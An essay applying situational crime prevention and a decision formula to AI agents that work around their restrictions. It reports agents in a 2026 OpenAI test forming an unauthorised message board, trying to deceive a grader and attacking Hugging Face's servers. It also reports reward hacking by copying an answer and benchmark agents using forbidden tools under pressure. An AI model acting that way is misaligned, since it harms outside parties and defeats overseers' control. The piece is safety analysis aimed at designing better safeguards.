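# Situational crime prevention as a model for AI safeguards

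## Situational crime prevention and the problem of AI workarounds

Situational crime prevention aims to reduce a specific kind of crime by changing the immediate setting in which people commit it. Examples include fitting steering locks to cars and hanging coats in alternate directions on a shop rail so that a thief cannot grab an armful. The method does not try to change the offender's character, upbringing or income. Researchers at the Home Office, the British government department then in charge of crime policy, set out the idea in the 1970s, and criminologists have since catalogued 25 techniques.

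Developers of artificial intelligence now face a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Its developers place restrictions on it, which are rules, permission limits or technical barriers meant to keep it from certain actions. Technical and organisational restrictions are also called safeguards. Sometimes an agent finds a workaround, a course of action that gets past a restriction to reach a goal the restriction blocks. One obvious response is to train the model to behave better, much as older crime policy hoped to reform offenders. The situational approach starts instead with the features of the setting that made the offence worth attempting.

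### Opportunity as a cause of crime

The approach contradicted the criminology of its time. In *Situational crime prevention*, Ronald Clarke (1980) described a consensus among academics and administrators that prevention had to remove the root causes of offending, for instance by reviving communities or creating jobs for unemployed young people. On that view, a physical obstacle such as a speed hump only suppresses an impulse, which will emerge another time and perhaps do more harm. Clarke thought theorists had become preoccupied with criminal dispositions and proposed starting instead with the choices offenders make.

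*Crime as Opportunity* (1976), a Home Office study by Mayhew and colleagues, made the first systematic case for treating opportunity as a cause of crime in its own right. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* reviews the study's evidence, some of which concerned suicide rather than crime. In Birmingham, suicides by domestic gas fell from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970 as the gas supply became less toxic, and that drop explained almost all of the fall in the city's suicide rate. In 1988, Clarke and Mayhew traced the figures for England and Wales and found a large and lasting fall in total suicides as non-toxic natural gas replaced coal gas. Other methods remained available, but the totals suggest that few people turned to them. Clarke and Mayhew argued that if losing one opportunity can change a decision as serious as suicide, it should also change decisions to commit crime,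 which presumably rest on shallower motives.

All new cars in England had steering column locks from January 1971. In a 1976 study, Mayhew and colleagues compared cars taken in London in 1969 and 1973. The number of new cars taken fell from 192 to 47, but the number of older cars rose from 725 to 871, and the total barely changed, from 917 to 918. So over those four years, the locks changed which cars people took but not how many. Mayhew and colleagues allowed that this might be displacement, in which blocked offending reappears at another time or place, against another target, by another method or as another offence.

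Their second case concerned vandalism on buses in Manchester. On buses with a driver but no conductor, the upper deck had more than twenty times as many incidents as the lower deck, where the driver sat. Supervision could explain at least part of this gap, which was too large to be explained by differences between the people who rode upstairs and downstairs.

Marcus Felson and Clarke made a stronger claim in 1998, arguing that opportunity not only decides when and where a crime happens but also draws in people with no special disposition to offend. They cited, among other evidence, a 1928 study in which Hartshorne and May gave schoolchildren the chance to cheat in tests, lie about the cheating and steal from the puzzles they were using. Large numbers of the children did so, and few resisted. If that finding generalises, it is a mistake to assume that locks matter only for a distinct group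 of offenders.

### Five aims and 25 techniques

Clarke and his colleague Derek Cornish developed a theory of how settings influence people's decisions to offend. It holds that people contemplating a crime take some account of the effort, the risk and the likely reward, though they need not calculate carefully or be after money. Most situational measures leave a crime possible but make it hard, risky or unrewarding enough that some of the people who would have gone ahead do not.

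The first lists of techniques followed directly from this. Clarke's list, printed in 1992 and again in 1995, had 12 entries, four each for increasing effort, increasing risk and reducing reward. His 1997 revision had 16 and added a separate heading for excuses. Rules such as customs declarations and hotel registration had previously been listed, rather awkwardly, under reducing reward. The 1997 version also reworded the older headings to refer to perceived effort, perceived risks and anticipated rewards. *Situational measures and mechanisms* treats this rewording as the most important change of that year, because it shifted the focus from the obstacle itself to how the offender perceives it. For example, a dummy camera can deter someone, but a real one may not if nobody notices it.

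Provocations were the last category added to the list of techniques, in 2003. Earlier lists assumed that offenders arrived with a motive and that the setting affected only whether acting on it was worthwhile. Richard Wortley objected that settings can also create the motive. According to the police reference page *Refresher*, the list of 25 techniques appeared in Cornish and Clarke's reply to him. They kept their theory of choice and fitted provocations into it, reasoning that people gain less from lashing out when nobody has provoked them. The textbook chapter notes that others think emotions and moral scruples also act on people directly, alongside any weighing of consequences.

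The table shows a selection from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's chart *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, which has five techniques for each aim.

| Aim | Some of its techniques, with examples |
|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Harden targets (steering column locks); control access (entry phones); control tools (limits on selling spray paint to juveniles) |
| Raise the risk | Assist natural surveillance (better street lighting); reduce anonymity (ID cards for taxi drivers) |
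| Reduce the reward | Remove targets (car radios that the owner can take out); deny benefits (tags that spill ink on stolen clothes) |
| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustration (efficient queues); avoid disputes (separate enclosures for rival football fans); discourage imitation (rapid repair of vandalism) |
| Remove excuses | Set rules (rental agreements); post instructions ("Private Property"); assist compliance (litter bins) |

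The entries in the last two rows look different from the rest. A lock or an alarm stands between a person and something they want. A well-run taxi queue at closing time prevents quarrels before they start, and a litter bin makes proper disposal about as easy as littering, so neither depends on people resisting a temptation they already feel.

### One crime at a time, one step at a time

Situational crime prevention targets specific crimes rather than crime in general, which is part of what makes it a method and not just a list of devices. Clarke's 1983 definition, reprinted on the *Refresher* page, limits it to measures "directed at highly specific forms of crime". Shop theft is too broad a category, and even theft from clothes shops may be. An analyst would rather study the theft of whole racks of expensive garments, because the people who do it face roughly the same obstacles and want roughly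 the same thing. The remedies are then almost obvious. Alternating the direction of the hangers slows the thief down, dye tags spoil the goods, and placing the rack beside the till keeps it in view of the staff. These measures would do little to stop a teenager from pocketing a lipstick, which they are not meant to prevent.

The other habit is to break the chosen crime into steps. In 1994 Cornish called the result a crime script, using the theft of a car for joy-riding as his example. The thief gathers tools, enters a car park, loiters without attracting notice, picks a vehicle, approaches it, breaks in, gets it moving, reverses out of the bay and leaves. Cornish paired each of these nine steps with a way it could fail. For example, the car park may be closed, a guard may notice the loitering, the driver may come back, an immobiliser may stop the engine, or the exit gates may be shut for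 the night.

A script is useful because some steps are easier to block than others, and someone who looks only at the final act will miss the easier ones. The break-in is the dramatic step and attracts most of the security spending, but shutting a car park's gate costs its owner much less than making every vehicle inside impregnable. Some steps also fail for trivial reasons. In Cornish's script, the thief may have forgotten the scaffold tube he uses as a tool and find it too much trouble to go back for it.

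### Graders, reward hacking and goal conflict

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. A grader, which is a program or a model, awards the score in training or in a test. It can check only some of the signs of good work, so an agent may earn a high score in a way the designers did not intend. This is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets and never finished the course. In a more recent case, an agent told to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high score. Its written reasoning included the question of whether this was allowed, followed by an answer of a few words.

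Goal conflict is the gap between what an agent can achieve inside its restrictions and what it could achieve outside them. The gap is small when the task is solvable, since permitted work will achieve nearly as much as a workaround could. It is large when the task has no permitted solution, and its effects are greater still if the agent has no sanctioned exit, meaning a permitted way to stop, ask for help or report that the task cannot be done. Such an agent can get no credit by staying within its restrictions but might get full marks by breaking them. At some threshold between these cases, a workaround becomes worth more to the agent than its best permitted option.

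### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems, and left off many of the safeguards used in its public products to see what the models could do. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into software through one specified weakness and bring back a string of data, called the flag, as proof. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never received a correct answer from any OpenAI model.

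*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks have no solution, because the target program cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. The test's developers did not intend this, but it is hard to tell in advance which weaknesses an attacker can use. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

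Agents with separate tasks in OpenAI's training runs were not supposed to contact one another, but in May they began leaving notes in an internal service that many of them shared. The notes grew into an unauthorised message board, and in early July its traffic brought the service down. Although one team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the board in late May, the people who handled the outage did not understand what it was. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the board, and the tests resumed. A new message board had appeared by 8 July.

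The agents that set up the new board came from runs that OpenAI had launched after the wipe, so they could not have read the old messages. A similar setting, with similar tasks and the same shared service, produced a similar board. Criminologists see a comparable pattern in places where crime persists even as the offenders change. The parallel is imperfect because the agents also shared a training history, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model. The setting, the agents' disposition, or both could therefore explain the new board.

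Over the next few days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers and some private data. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 percent of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI did not mean to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

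The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but, by OpenAI's count, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Part of that difference may arise because an agent that solves its task finishes and leaves, while one that cannot solve it keeps searching and has longer to come across the board. That explanation also shows how the setting contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI names the lack of a safe exit as a driver, because its agents rarely gave up and some turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort on a hopeless task.

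Within hours of the first messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag without doing the task. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, but the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the grader would. They therefore set out to learn how the grader worked and how to deceive it, and thought they might find this information at Hugging Face. When Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it found an interest in the grader in 97 of them, though the investigators did not check the labels in detail. Many agents kept working for days towards a score they could have had at the start. As Clarke's 1997 wording would lead one to expect, they acted on the reward they anticipated, even though the attack could not add to the reward they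 would actually receive.

Some agents hesitated or refused. One that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems wrote in its reasoning that it should not do real harm to outside infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead, although the sender had no authority to give it. Other agents refused outright, including one that read the board, described what it saw as clearly unethical and declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agent that had obtained working Hugging Face credentials, and had done much to make the attack possible, objected to a milder proposal. Another agent had asked the board whether it might politely email the owner of a private dataset to request access. The agent with the credentials vetoed the idea because it considered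 this manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had asked seems to have dropped it.

Such scruples seldom changed the outcome. Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it. They found no agent that tried to alert a human. One agent conceded in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The remark contains a frustration, an excuse and an appeal to what peers were doing, all of which the criminologists' table covers.

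Both accounts have limits. OpenAI was describing its own failure and drew partly on the outside investigators' findings, so agreement between the two accounts is weaker confirmation than it looks. The three investigators relied heavily on AI models to read transcripts that were far too long for them to read themselves, and they warn that those models made errors.

### Where a script of the incident would begin

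A crime script for the incident would start well before the break-in. An agent receives a task it cannot complete. It keeps going because stopping earns no reward, and starts looking for ways around the grader. It finds the board, adopts other agents' methods and aims, and joins the attack. OpenAI's staff first intervened in the middle of this sequence, at the shared service, and within days agents had restored what they lost.

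The opening steps may have been easier to change. OpenAI could have given credit for a well-founded report that a task was impossible, without removing every unsolved task, which would have spoiled a test meant to find the models' limits. It now says it is extending the use of graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI has yet to show whether that works on models as persistent as these.

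There is some evidence that the setting matters a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. With the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product in place, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. This is the company's own figure for what can happen, not an average, and the product setting differs from the test setting in several ways, so it is unclear which difference caused the drop. Still, OpenAI obtained the drop without retraining the model. The remaining practical question is whether developers can arrange the setting so that an agent rarely has reason to look for a workaround, much as the Home Office researchers asked about cars and buses.

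## When a workaround is worth the cost

Economists and criminologists have long compared what people expect from an offence with what they expect from obeying the law. The same comparison can help explain when a workaround becomes worthwhile for an AI agent, what each of the five aims changes, and why a restriction that stops one agent may fail against a more capable one.

### From expected penalties to rough-and-ready choice

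In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) used economic analysis to work out the best policy against illegal behaviour. He started from choices a society makes, such as how much to spend on police and courts and how heavily to punish. The spending helps determine the probability that the authorities discover an offence and convict the offender. These choices matter to a potential offender only through the probability of conviction and the loss it would bring. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, so a one-in-five chance of a 500-pound fine costs 100 pounds on average. Someone who cares only about averages will offend when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss.

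Few offenders fully calculate what they stand to gain and lose. *Modeling Offenders' Decisions* (Clarke and Cornish, 1985) treats crime as a choice without assuming such a calculation. It argues that a simplified model of "broadly rational" decisions can be good enough to guide research and policy, provided that it describes how people become involved in crime separately from how they decide on a particular offence. The paper uses residential burglary as its example. Research on burglars suggests that they work with little information, judging whether a house is occupied from a few cues, above all whether a vehicle is parked outside.

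For an AI agent, training is the nearest equivalent of becoming involved in crime, and a decision within one run is the nearest to a particular offence. The formula below describes that decision.

### The formula and a worked example

Suppose a workaround would bring the actor a gain G if it succeeded, and that it succeeds with probability p. On average, an attempt brings in pG. The actor spends effort e whether or not the attempt succeeds. With probability q someone catches the actor, who then loses L, so the expected loss is qL, much as in Becker's analysis. The last deduction is m, the weight the actor gives to the rule itself, apart from any penalty for breaking it. A person who would not steal even from an unattended shop has a large m. What remains has to beat V, the value of the best permitted option, so the actor tries the workaround when

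pG − e − qL − m > V

V represents the incentives for conformity, which are easy to overlook in a discussion of crime. *Offender Decision-Making in Criminology* (Pogarsky, Roche and Pickett, 2018) discusses these incentives as well as those for crime. The goal conflict is G minus V, so it equals G if permitted work would achieve nothing. All the terms stand for what the actor believes.

Suppose p = 0.5, G = 10, e = 2, q = 0.2, L = 5, m = 1 and V = 0, in arbitrary units. The expected gain is 5. Subtracting 2 for effort, 1 for the expected loss and 1 for the rule leaves a net value of 1, which is more than zero, so the actor tries the workaround. A moderate change in almost any term would reverse the decision. Each change in the table, made alone, leaves the workaround worth 0.5 less than the permitted option.

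| Term | Old value | New value | What could bring the change about |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of success | 0.5 | 0.35 | Raising the effort: a barrier that defeats more attempts |
| e, effort | 2 | 3.5 | Raising the effort: more steps, or tools that are harder to get |
| q, chance that someone catches the actor | 0.2 | 0.5 | Raising the risk: closer monitoring, less anonymity |
| L, loss if caught | 5 | 12.5 | Heavier penalties, in human crime mostly a matter for the courts |
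| G, gain | 10 | 7 | Reducing the reward: removing the target or spoiling the benefit |
| m, weight of the rule | 1 | 2.5 | Removing excuses: clear rules at the point of decision |
| V, best permitted option | 0 | 1.5 | Reducing provocations: a permitted route that works, or a sanctioned exit that earns some credit |

The loss has to grow two and a half times because the actor expects to suffer it only one time in five, whereas an extra unit of effort counts in full. Provocations could also have gone in the row for G, as Cornish and Clarke's reply to Wortley implies. When an agent's permitted tools keep failing, though, the more natural remedy is to repair them, which raises V.

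The numbers are invented, and a real developer would struggle to estimate m for any agent. The formula is useful for comparing settings. It shows which way each change should push, and that several small changes can add up to a large one.

### Small conflicts and abler agents

If the gain in the original example drops from 10 to 4, the expected gain falls to 2. The deductions still total 4, so the workaround now has a net value of −2. The conflict has become too small to make the attempt worthwhile, even though nobody has strengthened a barrier or added a monitor.

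Rearranging the formula gives the size of gain at which the decision changes:

G = (V + e + qL + m) / p

When V is zero, this is the threshold of goal conflict. In the example, the threshold is 4 divided by 0.5, or 8, so a gain of 10 is above it and a gain of 4 is well below.

Now suppose that a more capable agent succeeds nine times in ten and finds the attempt almost effortless, so that p = 0.9 and e = 0.2. The same gain of 4 is now worth 3.6 on average, the deductions fall to 2.2, and the net value is 1.4. The threshold drops from 8 to about 2.4. Replacing a model with a more capable one, and changing nothing else, may therefore make workarounds worthwhile in conflicts where they weren't before, even if the new model gives the rules exactly as much weight as the old one did.

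Greater ability can lower the threshold only so far. An agent that always succeeded without effort would still face the expected loss and the weight of the rule, which total 2 in the example. Barriers would add nothing against such an agent, and everything would depend on detection, consequences, the rule and the permitted alternatives. Present agents are not that capable, but effort that would wear a person out may be little burden to them, as with the agent in the next section that spent an hour getting past a sandbox.

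The formula also assumes that an actor who tries the workaround gives up the permitted option. Agents can often try, fail and then do the permitted thing anyway. In that case a failed attempt still leaves them with V, and the comparison becomes

pG − e − qL − m > pV

With the original numbers and a permitted option worth 1.5, the actor's choice depends on whether trying the workaround forfeits that option. If it does, the actor compares 1 with 1.5 and doesn't try the workaround. If the actor can still take the option after a failed attempt, it compares 1 with 0.75 and tries the workaround. Credit for reporting an impossible task should therefore deter workarounds more when an agent loses the credit by attempting one first, provided the grader can detect the attempt.

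### What happened when gas lost its poison

Clarke and Mayhew's suicide figures from the period when domestic gas became non-toxic are a hard test of whether modest obstacles stop people who badly want something, which arithmetic cannot settle. Suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40 percent of the suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

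These figures put a rough limit on the net shift to other methods. Forty percent of the 1963 total is about 2,300 deaths. The total fell by about 2,000, so suicides by all other methods together rose by fewer than 300 a year. Even if all those extra deaths were substitutions, most of the fall remained. An unrelated fall in suicides by other methods could have hidden a larger shift, but the evidence on unemployment makes such a fall less likely.

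*The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71* (Kreitman, 1976) strengthened the case that gas was responsible. Suicides by gas declined in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of the supply fell. But suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups. A small national rise in suicides by other methods could therefore hide considerable substitution within one part of the population.

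Another explanation for that rise is unemployment. Between 1962 and 1971, unemployment in the United Kingdom rose while suicide fell, contrary to earlier British experience and to recent trends in other developed countries. In *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, Kreitman and Platt suggested that the loss of poisonous gas was the reason. Suicides by other methods rose and fell with unemployment, with a correlation of 0.88 between 1955 and 1980, where 1 would be a perfect match. But two series that both rise over decades can correlate strongly without one causing the other, and the correlation was lower, at 0.70, for 1964 to 1974. Kreitman and Platt thought the link was complex and probably largely indirect.

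Scotland and the Netherlands looked like counterexamples, because safer gas seemed to have had less effect on suicide there. Clarke and Mayhew examined both in a 1989 note, also titled *Crime as Opportunity* like the earlier Home Office study. They concluded that suicides by other methods had risen at the same time for unrelated reasons, which masked the benefit. This explanation fits the unemployment figures, but their theory also depended on it, and nobody can tell from national totals what any individual would have done if gas had stayed poisonous.

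On balance, the evidence suggests a large effect with some substitution. People may have found the other methods harder or more repugnant, which means a higher e or m in the formula. A crisis may also pass while someone lacks an easy means, a possibility the formula omits because it has no term for time. An agent's motive need not pass in this way, since its task stays the same until the run ends. A delay that would save a person may therefore only postpone an agent's next attempt.

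### Motorcycle thieves without helmets

Motorcycle thieves have weaker motives, and in West Germany the obstacle they faced was almost trivial, since they only needed to bring a helmet. The government required helmets on faster motorcycles from January 1976 and on slower ones from July 1978, but there was no penalty for riding without one until on-the-spot fines began in August 1980. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, used police records from 1972 to 1986 to track thefts through these changes.

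The rule without a fine had no visible effect on theft. Once fines began, thefts per 1,000 registered motorcycles started to fall, and by 1986 the rate was less than 40 percent of its 1980 level. That meant about 100,000 fewer thefts a year. Mayhew and colleagues attributed the gradual pace of the fall to stricter enforcement or growing knowledge of the law.

The law was meant to protect riders, and its effect on thieves was unintended. A thief without a helmet would quickly attract suspicion, so anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse now faced a higher q. He could avoid that by carrying a helmet, but this took some effort and forethought. It would hardly have bothered a professional who stole motorcycles to sell. The size of the fall in thefts suggests that perhaps most thieves had wanted a joyride or a way home.

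Mayhew and colleagues considered other causes of the fall and found them unlikely. The number of young people was declining, but that should have reduced other thefts too. Instead, all other forms of theft rose by 21 percent between 1980 and 1986. Similar falls had followed helmet laws elsewhere. In London, motorcycle thefts dropped by 24 percent, from 5,280 in the year before the law to 3,997 in the year after. In a Dutch survey, the share of people reporting a motorcycle theft fell from 10.0 percent in 1974 to 6.4 percent in 1975, the year the Netherlands brought in its law. None of these comparisons had a control group, but the same pattern appeared in three countries at different dates, so coincidence is a poor explanation.

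To look for displacement, the researchers first asked which other crimes would have suited the same thieves. They drew on *Understanding crime displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987), which gave the name "choice-structuring properties" to the opportunities, costs and benefits of a particular kind of crime. Offenders should switch only to crimes with similar properties. A youth who can no longer steal a motorcycle to get home might in principle rob someone for the taxi fare, but robbery means confronting a victim and risking a much heavier sentence. Cars and bicycles were more likely substitutes, and bicycles seemed especially plausible because most German "motorcycles" were mopeds.

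Car thefts rose by about 6,000 between 1980 and 1986, close to the increase over the seven years before the fines. Even if displaced motorcycle thieves committed all of those extra thefts, that would equal only 6 percent of the drop in motorcycle thefts. Cars are not an easy substitute because a thief has to break into one before starting it, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out. Bicycle thefts rose sharply in 1981 and 1982, then fell, and by 1986 they were well over 50,000 below the 1980 figure. That decline is weaker evidence against displacement because better locks had arrived from the United States. Household insurance also stopped covering bicycles around 1983 or 1984, which may have given victims less reason to report a theft.

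The case also shows how to apply the formula when there are several routes round a restriction, each with its own chance of success, effort and risk. Blocking the best route prevents a workaround only if none of the others is worth more than V. This was apparently true for many German thieves. Whether it is true for an agent with dozens of tools depends on how closely its remaining routes resemble the blocked one.

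### The compliance budget

The formula so far covers one restriction at a time, but employees usually face many. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) studied how the burdens add up. They interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended mainly on the actual and anticipated drawbacks and benefits of compliance for themselves, and on those they saw for the organisation.

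Employees follow security rules up to a certain point, after which compliance declines. Beautement and colleagues compare this limited willingness to a budget and argue that organisations should use it where compliance matters most. A long list of minor rules may exhaust it before an important one arrives.

The formula can account for this through V, because each burdensome rule makes permitted work less rewarding. Suppose permitted work is worth 3 without any rules, each rule subtracts 0.5, and a workaround has a net value of 1, as in the original example. Under three rules, permitted work is still worth 1.5, so the employee complies. Under five, it is worth only 0.5, so the employee chooses the workaround. The fifth rule may be unrelated to the one the employee breaks, so an investigator who looked only at the broken rule would miss part of the cause.

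Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest such a mechanism, but not to locate the point at which people give up. They also rely on employees' accounts of their own conduct. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, again traced their reasons for breaking policy to a perceived conflict between security and productive work. This larger set of interviews supports the same idea but does not measure a threshold either.

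Each approval that uses up steps, and each blocked website that held useful information, reduces what an AI agent can achieve within its restrictions before the run ends. This is true even though there is little reason to expect the agent to become resentful or tired the way an employee does. Restrictions that prevent no real harm therefore lower V and widen the goal conflict around the restrictions that do matter.

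### Testing agents whose permitted tool always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests how AI agents behave when the permitted way to do a task fails. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a task, a permitted tool and a forbidden one. The scenarios concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and self-proliferation, meaning attempts by an AI system to copy itself or gain resources. All the tools are simulated, so using the forbidden one does no damage. The instructions state that either tool would complete the task, but forbid one by name and describe the harm it would cause. Every call to the permitted tool then returns an error, with a notice that the fault is in the underlying system and that the agent has done nothing wrong.

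An agent first works on the task without added pressure. It then receives up to 12 messages of rising intensity, from senders of rising authority, starting with automated notices and ending with executives or board members. Each run uses one kind of pressure:

- a deadline
- financial losses
- a shortage of computing resources
- threats to the agent's own continuation
- offers of power
- weakening oversight

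The agent has up to 12 turns at each level. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the last level ends.

Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9 percent by the end of the full sequence. The models differed widely. OpenAI's o3 went from 2.2 to 10.5 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 37.1 to 79.0. A model that started low could still end high, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did when it went from 3.7 to 77.8 percent. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models would score.

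In the formula's terms, the test sets V close to zero and makes the workaround easy. The forbidden tool needs no input, so e is negligible, and the agent has been told that the tool works, so p is close to 1. Little besides the risk and the rule holds the agent back. Most models still kept to the rule in most scenarios without pressure, which suggests that m can have a considerable effect. The rise in rule-breaking during the sequence fits the prediction that a larger stake overcomes m more often.

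The fit is weaker than it appears because the score is cumulative. Sehwag and colleagues count a scenario as a failure if the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point, so the score cannot fall as the run continues. An agent with a small, constant chance of failing on each turn would also score worse after 12 more rounds, whatever the messages said. Many failures came immediately after a pressure message, including more than 90 percent of them for some models. But each message also prompts the agent to try again after a string of errors, so the timing does not show whether pressure or repetition caused the failures. A comparison group that received 12 neutral reminders would help separate the two effects.

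In a cleaner comparison from the same study, Sehwag and colleagues reran the full sequence with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool instead of an alarming one. They kept the tool's function, the explicit warnings about it and the number of chances to fail the same. The average failure rate rose from 46.9 to 64.2 percent, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. The penalty, the effort and the gain had not changed, so the weight the models gave to the rule must have depended partly on the tool's name.

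Agents could also declare that they were giving up. On average they did so at about a fifth of the pressure levels, and GPT-4o at about half. After an agent gave up, the run continued with the next, more urgent message. An approved way to end the run would have given these agents a better permitted option, but the test cannot show how many would have taken it.

The formula predicts that more capable agents should cross the threshold more easily, yet Sehwag and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its score, with a correlation of about 0.10. This is weak evidence against the prediction. Ability matters in the formula because it raises the chance of success and lowers the effort, but the forbidden tool in this test was equally easy for every model to use. A direct test would require some skill to get past the restriction and would vary how much. It could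 then hold the difficulty constant and vary the size of the gain. Such tests still wouldn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, where even very rare failures matter if an agent runs often enough.

### If the model does not weigh anything

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object that a trained model does not weigh benefits against drawbacks. It produces its next text or action from patterns learned in training, so the formula may describe a decision the model never makes.

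The formula can still hold despite this objection if it describes what training strengthened. Suppose an agent sometimes works around a restriction during reinforcement learning and sometimes keeps to it. Over many tasks, the workaround scores pG on average, minus any penalty when the grader catches it. If that average is higher than the score from permitted work, training strengthens the workaround. Effort also affects the score when runs have a limited number of steps or the grader marks down long solutions. A developer can build up m by penalising rule-breaking in cases where it would otherwise have scored higher than permitted work. The agent then behaves roughly as though it had compared the options, although the comparison happened only in the training process.

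A drawback of this interpretation is that the terms now describe the setting in which the agent was trained. Suppose the worked example is the training environment, with q at 0.2, so the agent learns to use the workaround. Its developer then deploys it under closer monitoring, with q at 0.5. An agent that knew about the monitoring and weighed its options would stop, but one acting from habit might continue until further training weakened the habit. Habit can also lead an agent to keep respecting a restriction long after it could easily get past it.

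*PropensityBench* offers mixed evidence on whether agents weigh consequences. The agents changed their behaviour within a single run, without retraining, so they were not simply repeating a fixed response. But renaming the tool also changed their behaviour, even though the stated consequences stayed the same, which suggests they were not weighing those consequences carefully. The agents also knew the rule. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" more than 99 percent of the time.

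People also respond to labels and break rules they can recite, so Clarke and Cornish settled for a model of choice that was good enough. Criminologists can at least check such a model against decades of data on thieves, whose abilities change slowly. Developers have much less data on a new AI model with a different training history. They can use the formula to identify changes that should help, such as closer monitoring or a better permitted option, but they still have to test each change on that AI model in conditions close to real use.

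## Raising the effort and the risk

Most people picture locks and guards when they think of crime prevention, and these belong to the first two of the five aims. The effort techniques on the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's chart include hardening targets, controlling access and controlling tools. A determined, well-equipped offender can get past most of these, but many offenders give up early once the crime becomes a nuisance, as many German motorcycle thieves did when they needed a helmet. Governments introduced the electronic immobiliser specifically to stop thieves, and economists have measured its effect closely.

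### Compulsory immobilisers in the Netherlands

An electronic immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition, so a thief cannot start the engine by joining wires. The Home Office report *Reducing criminal opportunity* ranks it as the most important of the security devices that followed the steering lock. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in all new passenger cars from October 1998.

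*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) measures the effect of this rule on Dutch car theft. Simple comparisons of cars with and without extra security are misleading, because owners who pay for it differ from those who don't. The rule avoided this problem by making whether a car had an immobiliser depend on when it was built, not on how worried its owner was. The share of new Dutch cars with the device also rose abruptly, from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998, while features such as central locking spread much more slowly.

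The two economists had records of every car stolen between 1995 and 2008 and selected 24 models to represent the main classes. They calculated each model's theft rate by car age and calendar year. They compared cars built before and after the device became standard, controlling for differences between models, ages, calendar years and years of manufacture. Manufacturers adopted the device at different times between 1995 and 1998, so some cars built in the same year had it and others did not.

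The 2013 paper reports that theft was 72 percent lower for cars with the device than for cars without it. Part of the gap arose because thieves turned to older cars, whose theft rate was 26 percent higher once protected cars of the same model were on the market. After allowing for this shift, van Ours and Vollaard put the fall in theft at 46 percent. Their estimate of the shift is rough, with a margin of error from about zero to about twice the estimate.

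These percentages also need correcting, because the calculation used the logarithm of the theft rate, and a large change in a logarithm does not equal the percentage change. A drop of 0.46 in the logarithm is a fall of 1 − exp(−0.46), or about 37 percent, and a drop of 0.72 is a fall of about 51 percent. Van Ours and Vollaard give the net fall as 40 percent in the published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), and that is the better figure.

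The device cost about 50 euros per car. Thieves were stealing about 0.5 percent of Dutch cars a year, which would amount to roughly 7 in every 100 over an average car life of 14.5 years. Preventing 40 percent of those thefts would save about 3 cars, which agrees with the published estimate that 34 cars need the device to prevent one theft. At 50 euros per car, that is 1,700 euros per theft prevented. The larger effect reported in the 2013 paper gives about 1,500 euros. Both figures are well below the harm from one theft, for which estimates in studies cited in that paper range from 5,000 to 12,000 euros.

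Theft fell about twice as much for the two cheapest classes of car as for the others. For executive cars, which thieves stole about four times as often as small city cars, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from none. This fits the account of Dutch police investigators, who told the researchers that the device mainly deterred joyriders and people who wanted a way home after a night out. Professionals could still steal the key first or haul the car away on a lorry. Only a minority of thieves seem to have switched to such methods. The direct evidence for this is anecdotal, but there is better evidence in the fact that protected cars kept their advantage over unprotected ones for about ten years.

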